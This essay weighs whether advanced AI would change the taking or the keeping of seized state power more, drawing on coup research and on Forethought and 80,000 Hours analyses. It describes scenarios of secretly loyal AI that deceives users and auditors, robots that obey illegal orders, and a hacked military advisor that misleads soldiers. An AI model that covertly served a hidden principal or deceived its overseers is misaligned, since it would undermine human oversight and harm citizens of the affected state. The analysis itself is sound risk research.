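# Does AI change the keeping of seized power more than the taking of it?

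## What it means to take power and to keep it

A small group that wants to rule a country without a lawful mandate has to take control of the state and then keep it. Political scientists have studied both for decades, mostly by counting coups and comparing dictatorships. In the last few years, a smaller number of researchers have asked how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would affect each. Some expect AI to change keeping power more, because machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise turn on a ruler. Others expect it to change taking power more, above all in democracies, where coups hardly ever happen. Sceptics doubt that AI will change either very much.

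Seizure here means taking control of a state outside its lawful procedures, from the first move until opponents stop contesting it. Entrenchment means making seized power hard to remove, for decades or without a foreseeable end. Consolidation comes between the two, when new rulers fill posts with their own people and get ministries, courts and firms to work under the new order. The extreme form of entrenchment is lock-in, a situation so stable that it would probably last for an extremely long time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, that coup leaders with sufficiently advanced AI could stay in power indefinitely. They add that if the leaders control only one country, other states could still prevent lock-in.

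We can infer very little about whether plotters will keep power from the fact that their coup succeeded, because the standard data set a low bar for success. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week line is somewhat arbitrary, but they still apply it in the list they keep updating. By this definition, the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed, but a junta that collapsed on the eighth day would count as a success. Some plotters do not even try to stay in power. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, the officers arranged elections and barred members of the military from running.

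### Military coups and executive coups

A military coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of the state by part of its armed forces. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how one usually unfolds. A senior general sends battalions to the important buildings, intimidates potential opponents and announces victory over the radio. When nobody visibly resists, the announcement becomes believable, and people start to act as if it were true. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

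In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting head of government removes the checks on that office, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and then changing the law to give the executive more authority. Davidson's best example of the whole process is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The decline was contested for years and could have gone otherwise. Davidson recalls that opponents at one point locked up the head of state, who got out, won re-election and eventually became an autocrat. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) also treats Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as a protracted takeover that changed the country's type of regime.

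Executive coups are hard to count because they can lack a clear date, as with the end of Venezuela's democracy. Powell and Thyne exclude them by definition, and removed 52 such events from their list of candidates. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts only rapid moves by sitting leaders and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022, with another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. Baturo and Tolstrup include slow expansions of power, as well as expansions by leaders who were already autocrats, and count 495 events in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Their total is higher partly because it covers a longer period, but a good deal of the difference comes from their broader definition of a seizure.

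In a military coup, taking power and keeping it are easy to tell apart, because the plotters first seize the government and then have to govern. A president who packs the supreme court does both at once, since the same judges who approve the next expansion of power will also block attempts to undo it. If AI helps a president do this, the effect could count as either taking power or keeping it. The question of which step AI changes more is therefore clearer for military coups than for executive ones, though executive coups seem more plausible in an established democracy.

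### Why every ruler depends on other people

However rulers come to power, they cannot do much alone. Davidson and colleagues write that military force requires soldiers, government action requires civil servants, and economic output requires a large workforce. Even a dictator needs all three groups, and each can refuse to cooperate.

People can stop a seizure of power early by refusing to support it. Powell and Thyne recount that Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not gain support throughout the military. Civilian officials can also refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A leader who wants to remove checks on their power needs helpers to draft the orders and defend them in public,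 and most of those helpers want a justification they can believe.

Rulers still depend on other people after they take power. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a junta in Ghana that won its coup but then met such widespread dissatisfaction across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. Although the soldiers had the guns, they needed everyone else to keep the country functioning.

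Seizing power takes active help from a few people, sometimes a small minority of the army, and inaction from the rest for hours or days. Keeping it takes active work from a very large number of people every day, for as long as the rule lasts. A technology that replaces human helpers would therefore seem to help the ruler more than the plotter. But in an established democracy, the plotter usually cannot find even a few helpers. Davidson points out that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. Machines without those scruples would remove an obstacle that has so far been nearly absolute. Much of the disagreement is about which matters more, the ruler's need for many helpers or the plotter's difficulty in finding a few.

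Political scientists have a standard way to classify the dangers facing a ruler in power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) uses game theory and data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 to argue that every authoritarian regime must resolve two conflicts. The first, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, is with the population, which might rise up. The second, the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, is with the elites who help the dictator rule (generals, ministers, party bosses) and who might replace him. The usual remedy for the first can make the second worse, because a dictator who arms soldiers to suppress the population also arms people who can remove him.

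Svolik's division between control and power-sharing helps to sort claims about AI. Automated surveillance mostly affects control. A robot regiment that answers to the ruler personally also affects power-sharing, because it makes the generals dispensable. A coup by insiders is a failure of power-sharing for the ruler they remove. So if AI made a sitting ruler's allies loyal or unnecessary, it would lengthen that ruler's stay and make it harder for the next plotters to seize power, which could mean fewer seizures.

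### The AI that the debate assumes

The strong claims on this subject are about AI systems that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing control of a state: strategic planning, cyber offence, weapons development, persuasion, public administration and the control of military systems. They also assume that it can run robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers.

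In their report, an AI "surpasses" experts if it does better work than an expert for the same amount of computation, with the expert's computation estimated from the human brain. The report starts from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second. Dividing that by estimates for one brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, gives between one million and ten billion expert-level workers, all running day and night. The company could instead run fewer, faster copies. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does about 30 eight-hour days of thinking in a single day.

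The range spans a factor of ten thousand, which makes it a weak forecast, and it depends mostly on the assumption of parity with the brain. But the argument does not depend on the upper end. A million tireless experts who answer to one office would be a staff two-thirds the size of Amazon's, which 80,000 Hours puts at 1.5 million people, and none of them would have to be persuaded, paid or frightened into cooperating.

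Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all this was far beyond the AI systems of the time. As of October 2026, the gap has narrowed, most clearly in programming and hacking, where AI agents now finish jobs that take a skilled person many hours. It has narrowed much less in physical work. No army has robots that can do an infantryman's whole job, and people still staff the barracks, police stations and ministries.

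Better machines would end a ruler's dependence on people only if someone used them to replace soldiers and civil servants, and only if they obeyed the ruler's illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure against this, since military and government systems would be heavily scrutinised. They worry that the pressure will not be enough, because heads of state can claim a legitimate right to command, because lawful behaviour in a constitutional crisis is hard to specify in advance, and because wars and emergencies lead to hurried decisions. A capable robot army that obeyed the law would be less useful for a coup than a human army with a few disloyal colonels. How much AI changes the taking or keeping of power therefore depends on choices about deployment and obedience as well as on what the machines can do.

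### Three meanings of "more"

Suppose such systems arrive and a would-be ruler controls them. Whether AI changes the keeping of power "more" than the taking of it can depend on what we measure. We could measure the chance that somebody seizes a given country over some period, how long the resulting rule lasts, or the expected harm, which is the damage a seizure would do, weighted by how likely it is.

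Whether AI changes the taking or the keeping of power more can vary by country, as two examples with invented numbers show. An established democracy might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a seizure over the next decade. If AI raises that chance to one in a hundred and lets the usurper rule for twenty years instead of the usual ten, the chance has gone up tenfold and the length of rule has only doubled, so taking power has changed more. In a country where officers topple the government every few years, AI can hardly make coups much more frequent. But if the next junta lasts sixty years and its predecessors lasted three, nearly all of the change is in keeping power.

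Even the democratic case is open to argument. A tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% still leaves a 99% chance that nothing happens, so it may seem less important to a reader who cares about the absolute risk than to one who looks at the multiple. The two steps also interact, because plotters who expect to be safe once in office have more reason to try to take power. An AI system that helped only with entrenchment could therefore still raise the number of attempts.

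Expected harm puts chances and years on a single scale, but damage does not build up evenly over time. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in a short reign, between 1975 and 1979. It also considers whether rulers who were certain of staying in power would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though it does not find this particularly compelling. A regime that never ended would also make its errors permanent, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as fixed policy.

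Two people could accept every number in the democratic example and still disagree about whether the likelier seizure or the longer rule adds more harm. If most of the killing happens early, the second decade of rule adds little, and the tenfold rise in the chance of a seizure accounts for most of the extra harm. For the longer rule to matter more, the second decade would have to do over nine times the damage of the first. That seems implausible for an ordinary dictatorship, but less so if the regime becomes impossible to remove during those extra years.

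## The case that AI changes keeping power more

Plotters have often seized states without AI, but no ruler has ever held one permanently. A technology that helps plotters seize power can only make a familiar event easier or more frequent, while one that helps rulers keep it could bring about permanent rule for the first time. The strongest version of this view has four steps and a conclusion.

1. A seizure turns on what many people do within a few hours, in physical places such as barracks, ministries and broadcasting stations.
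2. Plotters can already manage this with small forces, so AI adds little.
3. Rulers later fall because their enforcers (the soldiers, police, informers and officials who carry out orders) defect, because rival insiders replace them, because successors change course, or because foreign states intervene.
4. AI could replace or watch the people behind the first three of these dangers.
5. So the larger change comes after the seizure.

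No single author makes this whole argument. It is pieced together from writers who were mostly answering other questions, and some of them would reject parts of it. Davidson and his co-authors, for instance, supply material for most of the steps but also think AI could greatly raise the risk of the coup itself.

### Why the seizure might change little

The first premise comes from Davidson's description of a typical military coup. AI could help a general choose when to act and write the radio announcement, but soldiers would still have to hold buildings. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter today has to convince those soldiers to cooperate.

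The factual basis for the second premise comes from Davidson and colleagues, who point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. This worries them because a plotter would need to control only part of an automated army. The inference that AI adds little because small forces are already enough comes from the reconstruction, not from them. It is plausible for countries where officers already topple governments, but much less so for established democracies.

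Timing gives the premise better support. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI: exploiting a command structure that gives one person too much authority, building in secret loyalties so that the systems covertly serve someone else, hacking the systems, or secretly building a private force. The first three work only if the state's military has already deployed autonomous systems. Plotters outside the government therefore have to wait for the state to buy these systems, which could arrive too late for them, whereas a ruler can order the systems and has years to install them.

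This argument does not apply to executive coups, because a sitting president already controls much of the government's purchasing and could have the machines in place before seizing power.

### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

Much of the history behind the third premise comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Caplan asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. He uses "totalitarian" to mean governments that set out to remake human behaviour, with an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. He thinks ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable.

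Nazi Germany fell only to military defeat. Caplan finds no serious internal opposition to Hitler once he was dictator, and expects that he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Hitler's followers did not push him into the wars he lost, since his generals favoured more caution.

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes softened under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who later removed him suppressed public discussion of the party's "mistakes" without bringing back mass murder. As the party leadership aged, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 the 54-year-old Gorbachev became leader. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991. China changed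 faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief power struggle Deng Xiaoping took over and in effect privatised farming.

Caplan argues that the new Communist leaders could have continued as before, but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He wrote for Econlib in 2010 that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He rejects economic failure as the explanation because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

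Caplan also argues that the successors lost heart because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw this most clearly because they had the most contact with the outside. A regime could isolate itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and Caplan thinks this would prolong its life for a few generations. But it would stop borrowing ideas from abroad, and might eventually fall so far behind that foreign states could remove it at little risk to themselves. A regime could escape this dilemma only if there were no freer countries, which is why he regards world government as the most dangerous political development.

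Caplan judges technologies by whether they help with succession. He expected little from better surveillance of the public, because totalitarian regimes were already extremely stable while their leaders stayed committed, and the later Soviet Union kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the threat came from closet sceptics who rose through the party. He therefore feared brain scans that could expose such people, drugs that made people docile, genetic tests or genetic engineering to select for conformity, and life extension for the leader. He mentions AI only in a footnote.

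This is weak evidence for a general law. Caplan complains that there are few cases, and counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. Much of his argument also depends on what would have happened under a different leader, which nobody can check. And the regimes he discusses had mass parties and official ideologies, which a group of colonels who had just seized power would not have.

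If he is right, though, his account complicates the fourth premise. Stalin and Mao already had enforcers who obeyed them until the end, so robot police would have solved a problem they had largely solved with people. They lacked a reliable heir. A new junta may instead lack reliable enforcers, because its own officers could turn on it long before its leaders die of old age. AI could help both kinds of ruler, but it would have to do different things for each.

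### Two longer lists of what ends a regime

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider governments of every kind in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They list four sources of past instability and describe how each might disappear.

- **Foreign intervention.** The Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also destabilise a state without invading it, as when a US fleet visited Japan in 1853 and the government, which had almost completely suppressed guns, began to rearm. A unified world would have no outsiders.
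- **Ageing and death.** New leaders may want different things from old ones. Medicine might stop human ageing, and AI systems would not have to die at all.
- **Technological or social change that favours new values.** Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such shifts would matter less once a dominant group was too far ahead for any rival to catch up, and would stop once there was nothing major left to invent.
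- **Internal rebellion.** In some rebellions, essential supporters such as the army take part or stand aside. Automating their work with AI that shared the regime's goals would rule this out. Other rebellions succeed even against loyal defenders, and a large enough gap in power between regime and population would prevent those.

Finnveden and colleagues use the list to show that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI. They say that the list is not exhaustive, that some items overlap, and that they are mostly arguing about what would be feasible, not what is likely. They also assume that somebody has learned to reliably give AI systems the intended goals. If nobody does, they think AI systems that no human controls may end up running the world, which would not help a dictator either.

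They add that a regime would not need perfect stability on its first day to entrench itself. It could invest enough to be secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries.

Finnveden and colleagues cite mixed evidence on ageing. Caplan treats succession as the main source of change in the Soviet Union and China, but a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would last only four years longer if people did not age. Both findings can be true, because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them, while Caplan's main examples were exceptions who had survived every other threat to their rule.

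An AI system that dealt with several dangers to a ruler at once could lengthen rule by much more than the sum of the separate gains. As an invented example, suppose that each year a ruler has a 6% chance of losing power to insiders or defecting enforcers, a 2% chance of dying and a 2% chance of falling to a foreign state. If those chances never change, the ruler lasts ten years on average. Removing only the risk of death raises the average to 12.5 years, and removing only the risk from insiders and enforcers raises it to 25. Removing both raises it to 50, with the foreign threat as the remaining limit.

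80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* groups the threats to a dictator's rule into external competition, internal resistance and succession, and argues that AI could help a dictator overcome all of them. For succession, it suggests that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. It also accepts that new technology could make it harder to entrench power, for instance by helping resistance movements share information.

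Its simplified calculation puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. This doesn't necessarily weaken the argument, because the figure covers only a regime that emerges, comes to dominate at least a substantial part of the world and then entrenches itself indefinitely. A junta that ruled one country for forty years instead of five would fit the fifth step but fall far short of that standard.

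Foreign pressure is the one danger that the fourth premise does not cover, and writers disagree about whether AI would remove it too. 80,000 Hours thinks a state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or force them to comply. Bostrom had raised a similar possibility with Caplan, who answered that modern communications made it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance, and name the United States as the current leader. So a usurper there might have little to fear from abroad, but foreign pressure would still be a serious danger to one in a small country that imported its AI.

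### Replacing people and watching them

The fourth premise contains two claims. The first is that machines could do the work of people who might otherwise defect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, whose loyalty may always waver. Davidson and colleagues add that replacing workers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that a ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped with the coup. They expect this to give the new ruler "an unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". This is the closest they come to the fifth step, but they do not claim that AI would change keeping power more than taking it.

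The second claim is that AI could watch the people it did not replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to process vast amounts of data to identify dissenters. This could happen well before robots can do a soldier's job. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. It finds that enabling these practices does not necessarily require advanced or even highly accurate AI. Heavy reliance on automation, centralised data and weak oversight can be enough. But this finding is about how governments design and use these systems, not how long their rulers last.

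Caplan's doubts about surveillance apply here, since spying on the public would not have revealed a future Gorbachev. Watching officials might be more useful if software could infer their private doubts from years of messages and decisions, as Caplan imagined brain scans doing. But a ruler who used AI only for surveillance would still need people to make arrests and guard the palace.

Replacing people with machines would remove that need, provided the machines stayed obedient. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that they will not, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime cannot threaten or punish a machine as it would a person, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. This lack of leverage would matter less if developers could build in obedience from the start, but it would matter a great deal if the systems developed in ways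 nobody had intended.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and more on its claim that machines can replace enforcers than on its claim about surveillance. If the second premise is wrong and AI makes seizures much easier, the longer rule that follows could still be the larger change. But if machines cannot do the enforcers' work, or cannot be trusted to keep doing it for the ruler, officers can still mutiny and police can still refuse to shoot. Better surveillance would give the ruler more warning, but the ruler would still need people to act on it.

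## The case that AI changes taking power more

Machines that could do the enforcers' work for a ruler could also do it for someone trying to become one. Davidson and colleagues worry mostly about that person. They argue that too few people today would help a small group seize an established democracy, and that advanced AI could provide the help instead. If they are right, AI would make possible something that has hardly ever happened, whereas many governments have already lasted for decades.

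### The three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, which they call singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Each would let a plotter do without people whose help coups have always needed.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one person or small group above the law. Heads of state are well placed to obtain it because they already have authority over armies and civil servants. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, officials hurry to buy robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a foreign rival rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Even if nobody is planning a coup when the robots arrive, they replace the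 soldiers who would have refused such orders.

Davidson said on AXRP that singular loyalty could be enough on its own, because a president with an obedient robot army would not need brilliant strategic advice. The president could order drones to clear away protesters, ignore the courts more and more openly, and replace officials who objected. Existing US law might permit such an army. Davidson thinks the Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control of the military, but it was written without robots in mind, and he is not confident that its text would forbid a robot army. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if the army were legal, anyone who resisted it might be the one staging a coup.

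An AI system is secretly loyal if it appears to serve its users or the law while covertly serving someone else. Such systems would be useful to the head of an AI company, who has no legal claim to command an army. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive whose AI systems already do most of the company's research. The executive tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually a secretly loyal system designs or runs military equipment. Human researchers asked to do this work might report it, but when AI systems do it, no employee has to know. The army buys the equipment without knowing about the secret loyalty.

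Secretly building loyalty into AI systems faces much greater technical obstacles than a president's public demand for loyalty. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but that this deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become harder to detect, especially if auditors have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. Davidson gave AXRP two reasons to doubt that such a scheme would work. Someone might expose it years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. A real automated army would also probably use hundreds of specialised systems, so the loyalty would have to survive in all the designs that mattered, including any that contractors reviewed. He thinks this may turn out to be impossible.

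Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. A plotter among them can use AI for work that would otherwise require recruiting planners, hackers and weapons engineers. Davidson and colleagues expect that a single AI project could eventually do more thinking about military technology in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If robots also did the manufacturing, the project's leaders could build weapons without a workforce that might notice and warn the government. The researchers give the example of a government that tries to break up a monopoly, whose chief executive responds by ordering the company's robots to build an army of tiny drones.

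This example depends on very rapid progress in AI and robotics. Davidson told AXRP it was "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or government. He thought its most obvious use would be working out how to get such systems in place. A president might ask for a political strategy to push them through, while a company head might ask how to hide the systems' loyalty from auditors. Exclusive access is therefore dangerous mainly as a route to the other two, unless AI becomes capable enough to build a winning force from a few factories.

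### The base-rate argument

Military coups have almost never happened in mature democracies, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions. They argue that automating the military could remove this obstacle and let one person carry out a coup without any human support.

If that explanation is correct, a democracy's peaceful record is weak evidence about what would happen once machines had replaced its soldiers. The United States is the most important case because it is a mature democracy and, according to Davidson and colleagues, the leading AI power. It could be among the first countries to deploy such machines.

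The record may also be weaker evidence about ambition than it seems. Davidson and colleagues think that many leaders might be opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they found themselves with a clear chance of success. Few people in a mature democracy have ever had such a chance, so we don't know how many would have taken it. AI could therefore increase the number of attempts without making anyone more ambitious.

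The argument so far stays close to what Davidson and colleagues say, but concluding that AI changes taking power *more* requires a comparison they do not make. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and the Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and neither needed AI to establish itself. A military coup in the United States, by contrast, would have no precedent, so on this comparison the seizure is the more novel event.

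The comparison works for rule that lasts decades, but not for permanent rule, which Davidson and colleagues think AI could allow. Coups in mature democracies are very rare, but permanent rule has never happened.

The base rate is also higher if we count executive coups. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies had recently looked much less robust against these than against military coups, and in 2025 he gave Hungary as an example of a leader gradually removing checks and balances. He called executive coups rare but "not off the cards at all", even without AI. A sitting president is also the person best placed to demand singular loyalty. If executive coups are the most likely route to power, AI would increase a risk that was already worth worrying about, and the proportional increase would be smaller than the history of military coups suggests.

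Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he described as "very made up". He based it on two uncertain steps, each with about a 40% chance, though these multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company and a president could each attempt a coup. He gave no time period, so we cannot compare his estimate with a historical rate of coups per year. Still, he has studied the question closely and thinks the risk is far from negligible.

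Davidson is more pessimistic about China and Russia, where he thinks the leaders have already completed at least half the steps of an executive coup. But he adds that AI in China might just entrench the existing system. For those countries, his view fits the case that AI changes keeping power more. The base-rate argument is about established democracies, and it would matter much less if an autocracy took the lead in AI.

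### The gateway argument

Someone who thinks the seizure matters most can accept that AI would also help rulers stay in power. A new ruler can use the robots that surrounded parliament during the coup against later protests and plots. Davidson told AXRP that once people with this kind of control seize power, they "just hang onto control". On this view, whoever controls the AI workforce during the seizure already has the means to stay, so the contest over the seizure decides the country's long-term future.

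Courts, legislators, auditors and rival companies can all act before a seizure of power, but they may have no power to do so afterwards. This is a good reason to concentrate on prevention. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend measures for governments and companies to take in advance, for example that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armies should buy those systems from several providers.

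The gateway argument is a weaker reason to think that AI changes taking power more. The chance of lasting rule is the chance of a seizure multiplied by the chance that a seizure leads to lasting rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of seizures would lead to lasting rule without AI and 95% would with it. With AI, lasting rule would then depend almost entirely on whether someone seized power, as the gateway argument claims, but only because AI had made a new ruler nineteen times as likely to stay. The argument therefore depends on AI greatly changing the keeping of power.

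It also does not apply to every seizure that AI might assist. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A handful of officers hack it so that it tells everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers then take the main government buildings almost unopposed. But the army is still made up of people, who may soon learn that the officers tricked them. AI has helped the officers seize power without giving them a workforce that would help them keep it.

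Where the gateway argument does apply, the decisive moment may come before the coup. Davidson told AXRP that a government that automates its army also decides, perhaps without meaning to, whom the machines will support in a constitutional crisis. The government could settle this in a procurement contract years before anyone gives an illegal order. If the contract requires the machines to obey the president personally, the president will have the means to seize power and keep it as soon as they are delivered.

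### Why the same machines support both views

The best reply to this whole case is that the mechanism Davidson and colleagues describe applies to keeping power as well as taking it. If robots can replace the soldiers a plotter needs, they can also replace the soldiers who might later overthrow the plotter. The same goes for civil servants, who could otherwise refuse a coup leader's orders during the seizure or at any time after it. Davidson and colleagues add that an established autocrat could use many of the same techniques to consolidate power. The mechanism alone is therefore no reason to think AI would change one step more than the other.

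If the other arguments are evenly balanced, AI might still change taking power more, because taking power may require less automation than keeping it. A coup can succeed with a small part of the army if the rest does not intervene, so a plotter might need only a few automated units. A ruler who wanted to be independent of the population would have to automate most of the army, the administration and the economy. If automation spreads gradually, it could therefore help plotters some time before it makes rulers secure.

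Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that manual work may become more valuable for a while because it will be harder to automate than office work. Workers would then temporarily gain leverage. A president who took power in those years with a few loyal robot units would still need electricians and lorry drivers, who could strike. Hadshar thinks that once machines could do those jobs too, strikes would stop working and armed resistance would make no difference against a fully automated military. AI might therefore change taking power more in the early years of automation and keeping power more later on.

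### Hadshar on concentration without a coup

Hadshar also doubts that a seizure is as central as Davidson thinks. She is still very concerned about power grabs, but told 80,000 Hours that she gives more weight than he does to wealth and to control over what people know. She expects the worst outcomes to come from a combination of these.

Her example is a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with biased AI systems run by large technology companies. As a result, the candidates are people the companies approve of. Almost nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and are mostly content. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes.

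AI could make wealth more useful for taking power because it would make money much easier to turn into labour. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the same person could pay for more computing power and run more copies of an AI system. Governments might also come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of citizens, which would give them less reason to care what citizens want.

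Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. Citing figures from memory, she puts oil at about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because it depends on oil less. Today's democracies have some protection if institutions made the difference, but they may have little if the degree of dependence did, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. She offers both explanations as hypotheses, and a handful of countries is too few to show which is right.

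Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants this outcome, including most of today's elite, so people should be able to stop it. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast, or people might not understand what was happening until it was too late. But she accepts that the slower economic changes are harder to predict and to influence now, and considers this a reason to focus on them less.

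If power did concentrate in this way, a count of coups would not include it, and there might be no single day on which soldiers or judges could refuse to cooperate. It could also reverse the usual order of taking power and keeping it. Hadshar points out that it is difficult for a government to cancel an election today because the consequences would harm it so much. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers might suffer no such harm. It would be very hard to remove before it did anything illegal, and could seize formal power later at little risk, or never do so.

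## The case that AI changes neither very much, or weakens rulers

Both views so far assume that whoever controls the best AI can turn it into obedient soldiers, police and officials. Some sceptics doubt this because they expect institutions to adopt AI too slowly for anyone to gain a sudden advantage, and others because they expect a ruler's opponents to have AI as well. A few go further and argue that depending on AI will make autocrats less secure.

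### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and they expect its effects to be profound but gradual. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages. Developers create a capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI does not remove the limits on the later stages. Institutions are especially unpredictable because reforming them often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are enormous and obvious.

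A state consists largely of organisations like that. Suppose a president orders the army to replace its infantry with robots by next summer. Somebody still has to repair and supply the robots and find out what they do badly. Officers who dislike the plan can slow all of this down without openly disobeying.

Even organizations that adopt AI eagerly may keep their staff. Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. But a hospital has no reason to fear its radiologists, while a ruler who worries about mutiny wants machines in order to get rid of people. He might accept machines that fight less well than soldiers if they are less likely to rebel.

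The evidence on adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a single product change removed much of the barrier to adoption. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American economy in May 2026, when growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

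These figures fit slow adoption, but they show little about political power. An army could automate a few battalions, or a ministry could automate its surveillance, without visibly affecting unemployment. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch describes faster change inside the American state. An executive at the software company Palantir said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the government's "central operating system", and Veitch thinks this is steadily coming true under the second Trump administration. He gives no measure of how much government work the software does.

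Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use AI to cause harm before organisations adopt it. But most of the AI-enabled military coups that Davidson and colleagues describe need an army that has already automated, so slow adoption would still protect a democracy against those coups.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against a ruler who is already secure. A party that has governed for seventy years can wait another twenty for slow procurement. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, AI might still change keeping power more than taking it. They don't regard slow change as harmless, either. Their original essay lists mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and the concentration of power among the risks of AI as a normal technology.

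### Opponents with the same tools

Slow adoption would also give a ruler's opponents time to equip themselves. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power a pressing problem, but it explains why power might stay distributed by default. AI's abilities in persuasion or AI research may prove limited, so that no developer gets far ahead. Competition may lead developers to keep releasing better models to customers. Voters, civil society and the media would try hard to keep the power they have. Plotters might hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them.

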